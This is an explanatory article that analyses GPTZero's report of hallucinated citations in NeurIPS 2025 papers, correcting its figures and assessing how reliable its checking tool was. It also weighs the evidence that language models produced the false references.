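# The hallucinated citations found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025

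## What did the report find?

In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, cited works that do not exist. GPTZero had used a new tool to check the references in 4,841 of the accepted papers. It claimed to have found hundreds of false references and published a table of 100, drawn from about 1% of the papers. Fortune magazine was the first to report the story, on 21 January.

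NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is an annual conference that began in 1987. It counted about 26,000 registrants for its 2025 meeting in San Diego and Mexico City. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, while scientists in other fields would use journals. They submit finished papers for peer review, in which volunteer researchers read and score them. NeurIPS let reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read before assigning them, and at least three reviewers read each submission. Senior researchers called area chairs then weighed the reviews. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.52%).

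Having a paper accepted at NeurIPS can help a researcher's career. Writing in Fortune, Goldman (2026) describes the conference as a place where AI laboratories recruit and a strong showing can lead directly to a job offer. Universities also often base hiring and tenure decisions on peer-reviewed papers.

A reference is an entry in the list of works cited at the end of a paper. It gives the authors, the title, the venue (the journal or conference that published the work) and the year. Often it also has page numbers and an identifier, a code or link that should lead to exactly one work. The most common identifiers in this field are the DOI, which journals and conferences attach to their articles, and the number that arXiv assigns to each paper. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post their work, often before peer review.

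A reference to a work that does not exist cannot serve any of the purposes of a citation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) lists three: supporting a claim about what earlier work established, letting readers trace a finding to its data and methods, and crediting the people who did the work. Goldman adds that a reference list is meant to show that authors have read the research they build on.

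GPTZero attributes the false references to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train LLMs to continue text with words that are likely to come next, so an LLM can produce a reference with every part in its usual place whether or not the work exists. A hallucinated citation names a non-existent work, or garbles a real one, in a way typical of LLM output and rare in human error. A flawed citation refers to a real work but contains an ordinary human error. GPTZero illustrates the difference with "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A citation that gives the title as "Deep leaning" is flawed, while one that credits the article to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in a journal called "Science & Nature" is hallucinated.

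### One entry from the table

The first row of GPTZero's table comes from *SimWorld*, a paper that presents a simulated world for developing and testing AI agents. *SimWorld* cites WebVoyager, a program that uses screenshots to carry out tasks on live websites. WebVoyager is real, and He, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *WebVoyager*. The entry in *SimWorld*'s reference list compares with the real paper as follows.

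| Part of the reference | Entry in *SimWorld* | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | John Doe and Jane Smith | Hongliang He and seven colleagues |
| Title | WebVoyager's full title | The same |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| arXiv number | A January 2024 number with the serial 00001 | A different January 2024 number |

The WebVoyager entry in *SimWorld* (2025) gives the authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, stock names for unknown people. Its arXiv number has the right form and even the right month, but it leads to an unrelated article. A reader could find the real paper within seconds by searching for the title, but the entry does not credit the eight researchers who wrote it. An ordinary typing error would not replace eight names with John Doe and Jane Smith. The paper can also do without the entry, since the version on arXiv, under a slightly different title, does not have WebVoyager in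 its reference list.

### What GPTZero counted

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, the full account on GPTZero's website, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues say they scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted to the main track (91.5%). They do not explain why the other 449 are missing. The total excludes the conference's separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers.

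Each row of the table lists a paper, one of its references and a comment on what failed to match. GPTZero says a member of its staff confirmed every entry by hand.

Most of the papers in the table have one or two flagged citations in an otherwise unflagged reference list. The version online in June 2026 has 100 rows, one for each citation. In it, 22 papers have one row each and 25 have two. The other four papers have 13, six, five and four rows, 28 in total. The paper with 13 proposes a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 15 for the worst paper, two more than the table lists.

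GPTZero also ran its older AI-text detector on the same papers. It flagged two as probably AI-generated and 20 as probably a mix of human and AI writing, and did not flag the other 29. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the papers were likely AI-generated or showed heavy AI use, which is slightly more than the 22 of 51 that were flagged. Such detectors have a record of false positives, so their results are weaker evidence of AI use than the hallucinated citations.

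A chart in the report ranks institutions by the number of hallucinated citations. A paper with authors at two universities counts in full for both, so the bars add up to more than the actual total. The Decoder highlighted New York University, the source of the paper with the most hallucinated citations, and noted that Google is also on the list.

### Was it 51 papers or 53?

Shmatko and colleagues give two counts of the affected papers. Their introduction describes the 100 citations as "spanning over 51 NeurIPS papers", while the heading of the table gives 53. Goldman reported at least 53 papers, and The Decoder reported 51. Ansari, who classified all 100 citations for an academic study in February 2026, noted the discrepancy in a footnote and used the 53 from the heading.

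A recount supports the lower figure. The June 2026 table has 100 rows and 51 distinct titles. Ansari's breakdown, which includes 49 papers with one or two citations each, would require two more papers than the table contains.

The source of the figure 53 is unclear. GPTZero has edited the page at least once since publishing it, to add a correction from one listed paper's authors, so two papers may also have been removed from the table. Goldman, who spoke to the company, gives 53 as the number of papers containing all of the "hundreds" of citations, not just the 100 in the table, which would fit if two affected papers were never added to it. The 53 could also be a miscount. 51 is the number to use for the published evidence.

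Counting 51 or 53 papers makes little difference to the rate. Of the 4,841 scanned papers, 51 is 1.05% and 53 is 1.09%. Both round to the 1.1% that the NeurIPS board used in its reply to Fortune. Ansari's "approximately 1%" comes from dividing 53 by all 5,290 accepted papers, which treats the 449 unscanned papers as if they had no hallucinated citations.

### Two figures to correct

The line beneath the report's headline is wrong, or at least badly worded. It puts the number of accepted papers "with confirmed hallucinations" at 100 or more, but 100 is the number of hallucinated citations, which is twice the number of papers that contain them.

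The other error is in the growth figure for the conference. Shmatko and colleagues write that submissions rose by more than 220% between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575, and The Decoder repeats the claim. Both counts are correct and match those of the program chairs, but the rise is 12,108 submissions, or 128%. Shmatko and colleagues probably mistook the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2020 count, about 228%, for the percentage increase. About three quarters of the rise came in the last two years, since Goldman gives 12,343 submissions for 2023 and 15,671 for 2024.

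The papers with invented references did not necessarily take the place of honest ones. Shmatko and colleagues write that each affected paper "beat out 15,000 other papers", and the conference did reject about 16,300 submissions. But the program chairs say that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold and that space played a negligible role in their decisions.

### Why the counts are minimums

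The 100 citations and 51 papers are both minimum counts. The most obvious reason, though the least important, is that the scan did not cover every paper. If the unscanned papers contained hallucinated citations at the same rate as the others, they would add about five papers to the count.

GPTZero reports hundreds of hallucinated citations but lists only 100, and its table shows that the list is incomplete. The column of references is headed "Example of Verified Hallucination". For a paper on using language models to label data, GPTZero comments that one citation's title matches another hallucinated citation in the same paper, but the table doesn't include that other citation.

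The unpublished entries could raise the 1% figure, depending on which papers contain them. If "hundreds" means 200, and the missing 100 are in papers outside the table at about two per paper, as in the published half, the number of affected papers would double to roughly 2% of those scanned. If the missing entries all come from the 51 papers already named, the share would stay at 1%. Goldman's wording, hundreds of citations in at least 53 papers, suggests the second possibility, but "at least" allows for the first. GPTZero has not given the total number of false citations or the number of references in the 4,841 papers, so readers cannot calculate from the report what fraction of all references is false.

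GPTZero's definition also lowers the count. It excludes dead links, missing page numbers, obvious misspellings and other errors that a person might plausibly make, even when an LLM made them.

The scan also covered only references, so a paper with an accurate reference list could still contain invented claims. Alex Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, told The Decoder that the company planned to check appendices next. Cui expects more hallucinations there because fewer people read them. Checking a paper's content requires fact-checking, which is far more work than looking up a title.

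All of this assumes that GPTZero is right about the 100 published entries. Any that are genuine references, or that a person garbled without an LLM, would lower the minimum. The count of papers is more exposed to such mistakes than the count of citations, because 22 of the 51 papers are in the table for a single citation, and a mistake about any one of those citations would remove a whole paper.

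## How were the citations checked, and how reliable is such a check?

GPTZero's software, Hallucination Check, flagged references that it could not match to a source online, and a member of staff then decided which were hallucinated. Software of this kind also flags many genuine references, so the 100 published entries are only as reliable as the staff's judgement. GPTZero has said little about how its staff decided.

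### From reference list to table

The software, as Alex Cui described it to Goldman, uses an AI agent that GPTZero trained in-house. The agent searches the open web and academic databases for each reference in a paper. It then compares the reference's authors, title, venue and link with what it finds, and flags the reference if there is no match or only a partial one.

A flag means only that the search did not find a matching source online. Shmatko and colleagues note that many archival documents and unpublished works have no online source. They advise users to have a person decide whether a flagged reference is an AI-generated fake or an ordinary mistake. For the NeurIPS papers, someone on GPTZero's own machine-learning team made that decision.

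One entry in the table shows why the software has to compare all the parts of a reference with a single record. *MTRec*, a paper on learning users' preferences, cites a work called "DeepFM" by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, from a 2015 conference. The title belongs to one real paper, and the authors, year and venue belong to another. Searching for only the title or only the authors would have found a real paper.

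### GPTZero's definition

Shmatko and colleagues, who call a hallucinated citation a "vibe citation", list three kinds of error that mark one:

- combining or paraphrasing the titles, authors or locators of real sources (locators are details such as page numbers and identifiers);
- inventing an author, title, link or DOI, or the journal, conference or publisher;
- changing the authors or title of a real source, for example by guessing a first name from an initial, adding or dropping authors, or rewording the title.

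Errors that a person might plausibly make do not count as hallucinated citations. They illustrate the distinction with the "Deep learning" article and a 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, a language model for mathematics.

| | Real | Flawed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | A. Yang, B. Zhang, B. Hui and others | The same, without B. Zhang and with a stray slash | A. Yang, B. Yang, C. Yang and others |
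| Title | Qwen2.5-Math technical report: Toward mathematical expert model via self-improvement | The same, with stray spaces | Qwen3.5-mathematical report for iterative model self-improvement |
| arXiv number | 2409.12122 | The same | 2909.12233 |

An arXiv number starts with the year and month, so the one in the last column would belong to a paper from September 2029.

The line between a flawed citation and a hallucinated one is less clear than the table suggests. The flawed version lacks an author, but dropping authors is also on the list of hallucination errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) audited references in computing education papers and found that missing names were by far the most common error in author lists. It did not count an incomplete reference as hallucinated if the rest was correct.

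At least one entry in GPTZero's table is a borderline case. A paper on privacy cites MuSR, a reasoning test for LLMs, under its correct title, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference. Carelessness could explain the missing names but is unlikely to explain the added one.

GPTZero had used a narrower definition a month earlier, when it scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, did not count a citation whose title and authors clearly matched a real source, even if its other details were wrong. The NeurIPS definition has no such exemption, so a reference with the right title and authors but an invented DOI could count. The two totals therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

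### What does "99%" refer to?

Shmatko and colleagues write that the tool catches "99 out of 100 flawed citations". They add that its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate, but give no figure. The company told Goldman that the tool is more than 99% accurate. The two figures describe different quantities, and neither gives the chance that a flagged reference is false.

The claim that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations is about recall, the share of bad references that it flags. A tool that flagged every reference would have perfect recall. Accuracy is the share of all references, good and bad, that the tool judges correctly. Nearly all references are genuine, so a tool that flagged nothing would be more than 99.9% accurate on the NeurIPS papers. An author whose reference has been flagged would want to know the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

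Taken literally, GPTZero's claims also contradict each other. A tool that misses 1% of bad references and wrongly flags more than 1% of good ones cannot be more than 99% accurate, whatever the mix of the two. The company may have given Goldman its recall figure and called it accuracy. Neither of its reports describes the test behind the figure. It is also unclear whether "flawed" here includes hallucinated citations or has the narrower meaning used in GPTZero's table.

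### How many false alarms would there be?

A rough calculation shows why precision matters. Suppose the average NeurIPS paper has 50 references, so the 4,841 papers have about 242,000. Suppose also that 100 of these are hallucinated, and that the tool catches 99 of them but cannot find 1% of the genuine ones. It would then flag about 2,400 genuine references, and only one flag in 25 would be correct.

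These numbers are illustrative. The assumption of 50 references per paper is somewhat high compared with the neighbouring field of language processing, where *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found an average of about 42 in papers from three conferences. The assumption about genuine references matters more.

| Genuine references wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
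|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 240 | 29% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 4% |
| 5% | 12,100 | 0.8% |

If there were 300 hallucinated citations instead of 100, about nine flags in ten would still be wrong at the 1% rate.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, raised the same objection in BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. She reasoned that a 99% accurate tool would falsely flag 200 of ICLR's 20,000 submissions. Her estimate is probably too low, because the tool checks individual references, not whole papers. If each of a paper's 50 genuine references has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the paper has a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

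According to Esau and colleagues, GPTZero's tool flagged 90 of the 300 ICLR papers it scanned, and staff confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50 of them. The other 40 were false alarms, or 16% of the 250 papers without a confirmed hallucination. At 50 references a paper, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.35% of genuine references would produce about this many false alarms. At the same rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 850 references in about 770 NeurIPS papers, compared with the 51 papers in the published table. GPTZero has not said how many NeurIPS references or papers its software flagged.

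Sakai and colleagues had the same problem with a simpler method, which matched cited titles against databases. They flagged 1,035 of 7,236 papers from 2024 but confirmed a hallucinated citation in only 20.

### How do reference checkers perform in tests?

Two academic teams tested GPTZero's tool on references they already knew to be true or false. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one set of errors made by altering real references and another collected from real manuscripts. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) altered real references, usually changing a single field, and gave GPTZero the results as PDFs.

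| Test of GPTZero | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, generated errors | 1,809 of 2,500 (72%) | 623 of 3,586 (17%) |
| Shi and colleagues, errors from real manuscripts | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| Li and colleagues | 757 of 1,122 (67%) | 372 of 1,001 (37%) |

Recall of about 70% is well short of 99%. But both teams had built their own checkers, which did best overall in their tests. Both tests were also harder than spotting invented papers, because some of the false references were to real papers with only the year or venue changed. GPTZero might class these as ordinary flaws, but its claim is about "flawed citations", so it seems fair to include them in a test.

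The false alarm rates also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues deliberately reformatted about two thirds of the genuine references in their benchmark, for instance by abbreviating the venue or shortening the author list to "et al." Like GPTZero, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled with the real manuscripts that Shi and colleagues used. It wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references in that set, but none of those in their generated set. Untidy formatting probably explains much of the difference, although mistakes in the team's own labels could also contribute.

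Error rates this high also cannot have applied to GPTZero's own investigations. If the tool had wrongly flagged 17% of genuine references, fewer than one in 10,000 papers with 50 references would have had no flags. In the ICLR scan, 210 of 300 papers had none. GPTZero presumably required stronger evidence before counting a flag than the academic teams did when they read the tool's output. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but misses more bad references, which is another reason to treat the published counts as minimums.

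The largest comparison, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), tested 13 checkers on 1,119 references but did not include GPTZero. Twelve were LLMs working without a search tool, and the other checked only whether the DOI led anywhere. The DOI test wrongly flagged the fewest genuine references, 4%, but caught only 22% of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged the most, 70%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the best balanced, catching 92% of the false references and wrongly flagging 16% of the genuine ones.

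Kim and colleagues then calculated that, with such rates, even the checker with the best precision would be right in only about one flag out of six at a conference where 2% of references are hallucinated. Their best result came from combining their own rule-based program with an LLM that had search tools. The combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. They call this result an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test. In the NeurIPS illustration, where only 0.04% of references are false, even that combination would raise about 90 false alarms for each hallucinated citation it caught.

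### Why do genuine references fail?

Incomplete databases are one cause of false positives. Kim and colleagues let some of the LLMs look references up in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. But each database covers only part of the literature. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database gave a false positive rate of 73%, while flagging only those missing from all of them gave 5%.

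Databases are also slow to add new papers, and LLMs have no information about works published after their training. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. This is a particular problem in machine learning, where papers cite a lot of recent work. GPTZero's search of the open web should help with both problems.

Software can also misread the PDF. Li and colleagues found that a rule-based program read the authors' names correctly in only 86% of references, and that rereading the text with an LLM raised this to 98%. Misreading can also hide false references. Sakai and colleagues report that GROBID, a widely used program for extracting references, sometimes found only about ten of a paper's 50 references when the list ran over several pages.

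Sometimes a correct reference doesn't match the database because the database is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society and publisher. In 229 of them, the PDF had the correct reference and the ACM's data was wrong.

Other genuine references are hard to match. ICLR (2026), the organisers' account of that year's review process, gives the example of a paper whose non-English title the authors had translated into English. Li and colleagues also list nicknames, different spellings of the same name in Latin letters, and sources outside academic databases, such as blog posts and software repositories.

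Some references flagged as hallucinated turn out to be real when they are checked again. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a study of references written by LLMs, an automatic checker judged 75 references in a sample to be hallucinated. A second LLM with web search found that eight of them (11%) were real.

### How good was the human check?

Shmatko and colleagues do not say how many people confirmed the entries, what rules they followed or how often two of them would have agreed.

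Agreement between checkers matters most for borderline entries. One paper cites "Nanda, N. (2023)" for a work on reverse-engineering part of GPT-2. GPTZero commented that no title matches, but that the author may be Neel Nanda, who wrote several similar articles that year. A second checker might have called this a careless reference to one of those articles.

Other audits describe their checks in more detail. Sakai and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if they could find no such work, or if the closest work differed in at least two key details, such as the title and the authors. Denny and colleagues had a second reviewer search for every work the first could not find. At ICLR, at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had human experts review every flag before rejecting any papers.

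This check matters most for the 22 papers with a single entry in GPTZero's table, because a single flag is weak evidence on its own. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, only 5% of papers with one flag turned out to contain a hallucinated citation, compared with 61% of those with four. Misreadings rarely happen several times in one paper, so several flags together are strong evidence even before anyone checks them.

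The table gives each reference in full, so anyone can repeat the search. The staff's judgement also has some outside support. *AutoSciDACT* supplied the only correction on the page, which confirms that its reference was wrong and gives the right one.

In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) also ran all 100 citations through their own checker, which looks for matches in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and six as verified. Titles averaged 62 out of 100 for similarity to the closest real paper, but author lists averaged only 8.

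The six references that passed may not be genuine. All had titles very close to those of real papers, and in two cases the checker failed to read any authors and used the title score instead. One of the six scored 100 for both title and authors, so it is the entry most worth rechecking. The test only modestly supports GPTZero, because every reference in it was supposed to be false and so, as Neralla and colleagues point out, a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

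The most serious omission is a control group. GPTZero's definition depends on the claim that certain errors are rare in human writing. The company could have tested this claim by using the same software and staff to check NeurIPS papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ideally without telling the staff which year a paper came from. Any "hallucinated" citations in the older papers would have shown how often people make such errors without AI.

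### What can no existence check catch?

A check of this kind can show that a cited work exists and that the reference describes it correctly, but not that the work supports the sentence that cites it. Kim and colleagues do not test for support because that would require reading the full text.

Misrepresenting cited papers is an older problem than LLMs and may be a larger one than inventing references. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier study by Simon and colleagues, which found that computing education papers did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited. LLMs also misrepresent sources. BetaKit cites research on medical references by Kevin Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of LLM responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

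A citation check would also miss an author who asked an LLM for references, received real ones with every detail correct, and cited them unread. Li and colleagues warn that invented references can become harder to detect over time, because search engines may list them once a paper has cited them. A checker that took such a listing as proof would accept the reference as real.

### GPTZero's commercial interest

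GPTZero sells the tool it used, and its report also serves as an advertisement. Shmatko and colleagues end by recommending Hallucination Check to authors, reviewers and conference organisers as "the only tool of its kind", but Shi and colleagues list several competing products from 2024.

The investigations also helped bring in customers. Tian told Goldman that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check future submissions, weeks after the company published its findings about ICLR papers. Cui told BetaKit that the company planned to offer the tool to other conferences. GPTZero has since announced a partnership with EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and the announcement cites both the ICLR and the NeurIPS findings. ICLR later wrote that the automated system it used on submissions had a "significant false positive rate", but did not name the supplier.

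This commercial interest is less of a worry for the 100 published entries than for GPTZero's other claims. In each entry, GPTZero publicly accuses named researchers, who could easily embarrass the company by producing the cited work. Nobody outside GPTZero can check the "hundreds" of further citations or the 99% figures in the same way, and high numbers for either make its product look better.

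## What was wrong with the 100 citations, and did AI cause it?

Most of the 100 entries describe works that nobody can find, and the rest attach false details to real ones. An LLM is the most likely source of all but a few of them. That judgement rests mainly on the errors, because GPTZero had no record of how the authors wrote their papers.

### Five kinds of error

In February 2026 Ansari sorted the entries by what was wrong with them, relying on GPTZero's comments for the facts.

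| Ansari's name for the error | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details together | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different work | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled template text | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that no real work has | 1 |

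*Unmasking Puppeteers*, a paper on exposing impostors in AI-generated video calls, cites a nonexistent article, "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe. The citation names a real journal and gives a volume, issue, page range, DOI and web address, but the journal never published the article, and the DOI and web address are fake.

Ansari's example of partial corruption comes from a paper on control theory, which credits nine power engineers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine did write a paper together in 2020, so the authors and year are right, but the title, journal, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong.

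The paper with 13 false references contains a hijacked identifier. It cites "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" by Alex Wang and four others, with a working arXiv number that leads to an unrelated paper. A reader who clicked the link without comparing the titles might think the reference was valid.

Both placeholders are in *SimWorld-Robotics*, a paper on robot navigation in simulated cities. It credits two works to "Firstname Lastname and Others", and one of the entries ends with "URL or arXiv ID to be updated". The only semantic hallucination is the "Nanda, N. (2023)" entry on reverse-engineering GPT-2.

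### How far can the classification be trusted?

Ansari coded all 100 entries alone over three days, so there is no way to tell whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The categories also overlap. An invented paper with a sensible title fits the definitions of both total fabrication and semantic hallucination, and Ansari categorized such entries by whichever feature seemed most prominent.

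This rule makes placeholders look rarer than they are. Besides the two in *SimWorld-Robotics*, the table has three arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX" and a pair of authors called "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". All six fit Ansari's definition of a placeholder, but only two have placeholder as their main label.

The method also required a secondary label for every entry. This guaranteed what Ansari presents as a critical finding, that 100% of the entries showed "compound failure modes", meaning that each was wrong in more than one way. The most common secondary label, on 63 entries, was semantic hallucination, which indicates little more than that the title sounded plausible.

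Identifier hijacking is the main or secondary label on 33 entries. That seems too many, because GPTZero's comments mention an arXiv number that leads to the wrong paper in only 13 cases, and the journal details belong to another article in only a few more.

The count of total fabrications is probably too high as well, because a real reference can be so badly garbled that nobody recognises the work behind it. That would weaken Ansari's conclusion from the count that LLMs tend to invent references outright and seldom corrupt real ones.

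This happened with the entry from *AutoSciDACT*, a paper on automated scientific discovery. Ansari treats the entry as a total fabrication. It cites "Mineclip", dated 2022 and credited to Mehdi Azabou and others. *AutoSciDACT*'s authors told GPTZero they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper on self-supervised learning. The entry has the right first author and a title that also starts with "Mine", but the other names, the rest of the title, the year and the arXiv number are wrong.

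### An error "inherited" from the same paper

Ansari also proposes "contamination inheritance", in which LLMs learn false references from their training data and repeat them. The only example is a bibliography entry in *NFL-BA* (Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues, 2025), which improves the software that a moving camera, such as an endoscope, uses to map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The entry credits six people with a paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Ansari found the same false reference in an arXiv preprint of *NFL-BA*, mistook the preprint for a different paper, and concluded that an LLM had probably learned the reference from it.

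The preprint is an earlier version of *NFL-BA*. Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues (2024) submitted it to arXiv on 17 December 2024 under a slightly different title. The conference version has the same four authors and the same method. They most likely kept the false reference when they revised the paper, as authors keep most of their references. This case is therefore not evidence that LLMs repeat false references from their training data, though they may still do so.

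The preprint does give other clues to how the error arose. At least four of its last ten references have the wrong authors. One entry credits NICE-SLAM, a real mapping system, to the same six people as "Neuralrgb-d", and the next entry is a correct reference to the same system. Another names five wrong authors for EndoGSLAM, one of the two systems the preprint sets out to improve. A later version of the preprint credits EndoGSLAM to the right people.

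GPTZero lists a second false reference from *NFL-BA*, to "Airslam: Illumination-invariant hybrid slam". The reference is not in the December 2024 list, so it was added during revision. GPTZero found no match for its title or authors, but AirSLAM is a real system, and a later arXiv version of *NFL-BA* cites its paper correctly, with five different authors and a different subtitle. Like the *AutoSciDACT* entry, this was a garbled reference to a real paper.

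Even that later version has an entry by "C. Lichy and Other authors" on pages "zz–aa". It looks like a garbled duplicate of the next reference, a paper by Daniel Lichy and two others, one of whom also co-wrote *NFL-BA*. People don't usually misremember their own work this badly, so software probably caused the mistake.

### Are there two kinds of author?

According to Ansari, most of the affected authors used AI cautiously, to polish or fill gaps in a reference list, and ended up with one or two false citations, while a few relied on it heavily and ended up with four to 13.

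Using 51 papers instead of Ansari's 53 raises the average from 1.89 entries per paper to 1.96 and leaves the share of papers with one or two entries at 92%.

The larger problem is that GPTZero's list is incomplete, so these counts may understate how many false references each paper has. In the table, 25 papers have two and none has exactly three, which suggests that GPTZero may often have stopped at two. *NFL-BA* is listed with two, but its other versions contain several more references with wrong authors. If the conference version has them too, the paper belongs nearer to Ansari's heavy users.

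The counts also don't form the two clusters that Ansari describes as a "bimodal" distribution. The few papers with more than two entries form a long tail, which could result from one habit practised to different degrees.

### Did people make such errors before LLMs?

Denny and colleagues point out that researchers have always made citation errors, including references that match no real publication. We can't blame LLMs for the 100 entries without knowing which errors were common before LLMs.

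*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It covers the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from 2021, before ChatGPT, and from 2025. A program that used no AI compared each reference with six databases, and the researchers looked up by hand any without an exact match. They ignored misspellings and a few missing words.

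| Error | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited title does not exist at the cited place | 0 | 38 |
| More than half of the listed authors are wrong | 0 | 46 |
| Misspelled, missing or extra authors | Frequent | Frequent |
| Wrong DOI or arXiv number | Some | Some |

The two kinds of error in the top rows overlap, because a work that does not exist has no correct authors. The 38 false titles came from 13 of 353 papers and include reworded titles of real works. Few references had a DOI or an arXiv number, so Bienz and colleagues could not tell whether errors in these identifiers had become more common.

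These results support GPTZero's assumption that people rarely invent titles or whole author lists. They also show that a wrong identifier, or one missing or added author, is weak evidence of LLM use. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem made a similar distinction in *Phantom References* (2026). Their audit of conference papers counted only non-existent works and large author mismatches, and treated a wrong venue or year as an ordinary error.

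A count of zero does not rule out such errors. Bienz and colleagues do not give the number of papers from 2021, but if it was also about 350, the true rate could have been as high as 0.8% of papers. The rate GPTZero found at NeurIPS is only a little higher, at about 1%.

A much larger study suggests that the earlier rate was above zero. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security venues. Software flagged 2,530 of them, which 16 people then reviewed by hand over about a month. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference.

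This rate may include LLM errors, because authors could use ChatGPT for the last two of those five years. Xu and colleagues also judged references by their titles alone, so they could have counted a real work with a badly wrong title as invalid. Still, finding that 1% of papers cite an untraceable title would not be enough to blame LLMs. Most of GPTZero's entries have false authors as well as a false title, and the case against LLMs depends on these other details.

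People can also spread false references without inventing any. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying BibTeX entries without checking them. Many websites offer references for download in BibTeX, a plain-text format that typesetting software turns into a reference list. If a database has a garbled record, everyone who copies it repeats the mistake.

One of GPTZero's 100 entries looks like an error of this kind. *MaterialRefGS*, a paper on reconstructing shiny objects in 3D, cites an article on physically based rendering. The citation lists the author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering" and the issue number as "127137". The author's name is probably a heading that indexing software misread, and the number is probably the page range 127–137 without its dash. An LLM would be more likely to produce a believable name.

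### Which entries point to an LLM?

The best evidence of AI use is an entry with many precise details, nearly all of them false. Someone who half remembers a paper may get the title or year wrong, but has no reason to make up three co-authors, an issue number and a page range. A dishonest author might invent all this, but would be unlikely to name the co-authors John Smith and Jane Doe. Four entries also have suspicious page ranges, which begin at 1234, 2345 or 4567.

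Citations that give a real paper invented authors are nearly as strong evidence of AI use. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, a paper on training methods, cites a real 2020 paper with the correct first author but lists four co-authors who had nothing to do with it. Alex Cui of GPTZero told Goldman that no human would reasonably make mistakes like this. Bienz and colleagues' results for 2021 support his claim, at least for citations where most of the names are wrong.

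Several strange references in one paper suggest a faulty method of producing them rather than a single accident. Of the 100 entries, 78 come from papers with at least two such entries.

At least eight entries could have another explanation:

- The *MaterialRefGS* entry is probably a database error.
- The "DeepFM" entry in *MTRec*, which mixes two real papers, could come from pasting the wrong title into a BibTeX entry.
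- A paper on the theory of neural networks cites a "preprint, 2024" by four researchers who have published together. GPTZero could not find the title, but the preprint may be unpublished or may have changed its name.
- The MuSR and Nanda entries could be the work of a careless person.
- The "John Doe and Jane Smith" entry in *SimWorld* and the two "Firstname Lastname" entries in *SimWorld-Robotics* could be an author's own placeholders.

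It is hardest to tell whether AI produced the placeholders. Authors in a hurry sometimes type dummy text and forget to replace it, and "to be updated" sounds like a note from one author to another. The placeholder citation in *SimWorld* has the right title, which would make sense if a person had copied the title and left the rest for later.

The cited titles in *SimWorld-Robotics* are wrong too. The entries use the names of two real projects, DriVLMe and RobotSlang, but GPTZero could not match either full title to a paper. An LLM seems a more likely cause here than in *SimWorld*, because a person with the papers at hand would have copied the titles, while an LLM that had only the names might have made up the rest. A person working from memory could have done the same.

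Excluding all eight would still leave 92 citations in 45 papers, or 0.93% of the papers scanned instead of 1.05%.

### What have authors said?

*AutoSciDACT* told Shmatko and colleagues that "a mistake was made in the generation of that reference". The word "generation" suggests software, but the explanation does not name any. GPTZero's page has no explanation from the other 50 papers, including *SimWorld*.

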